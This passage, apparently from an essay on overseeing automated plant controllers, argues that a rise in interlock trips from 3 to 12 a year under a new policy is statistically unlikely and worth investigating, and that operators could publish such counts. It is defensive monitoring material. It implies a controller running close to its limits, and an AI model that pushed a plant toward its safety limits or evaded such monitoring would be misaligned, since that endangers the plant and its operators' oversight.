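Interlock trips are more common and therefore more informative. Suppose a plant had three trips in a year under its old controller and 12 in a year under the policy. If the underlying rate had not changed, a rise that large would happen less than 2 per cent of the time. Its operators would have good reason to investigate, even though every shutdown had worked. Companies could publish these counts, along with how close to its limits the plant was running, without revealing how their policies work.
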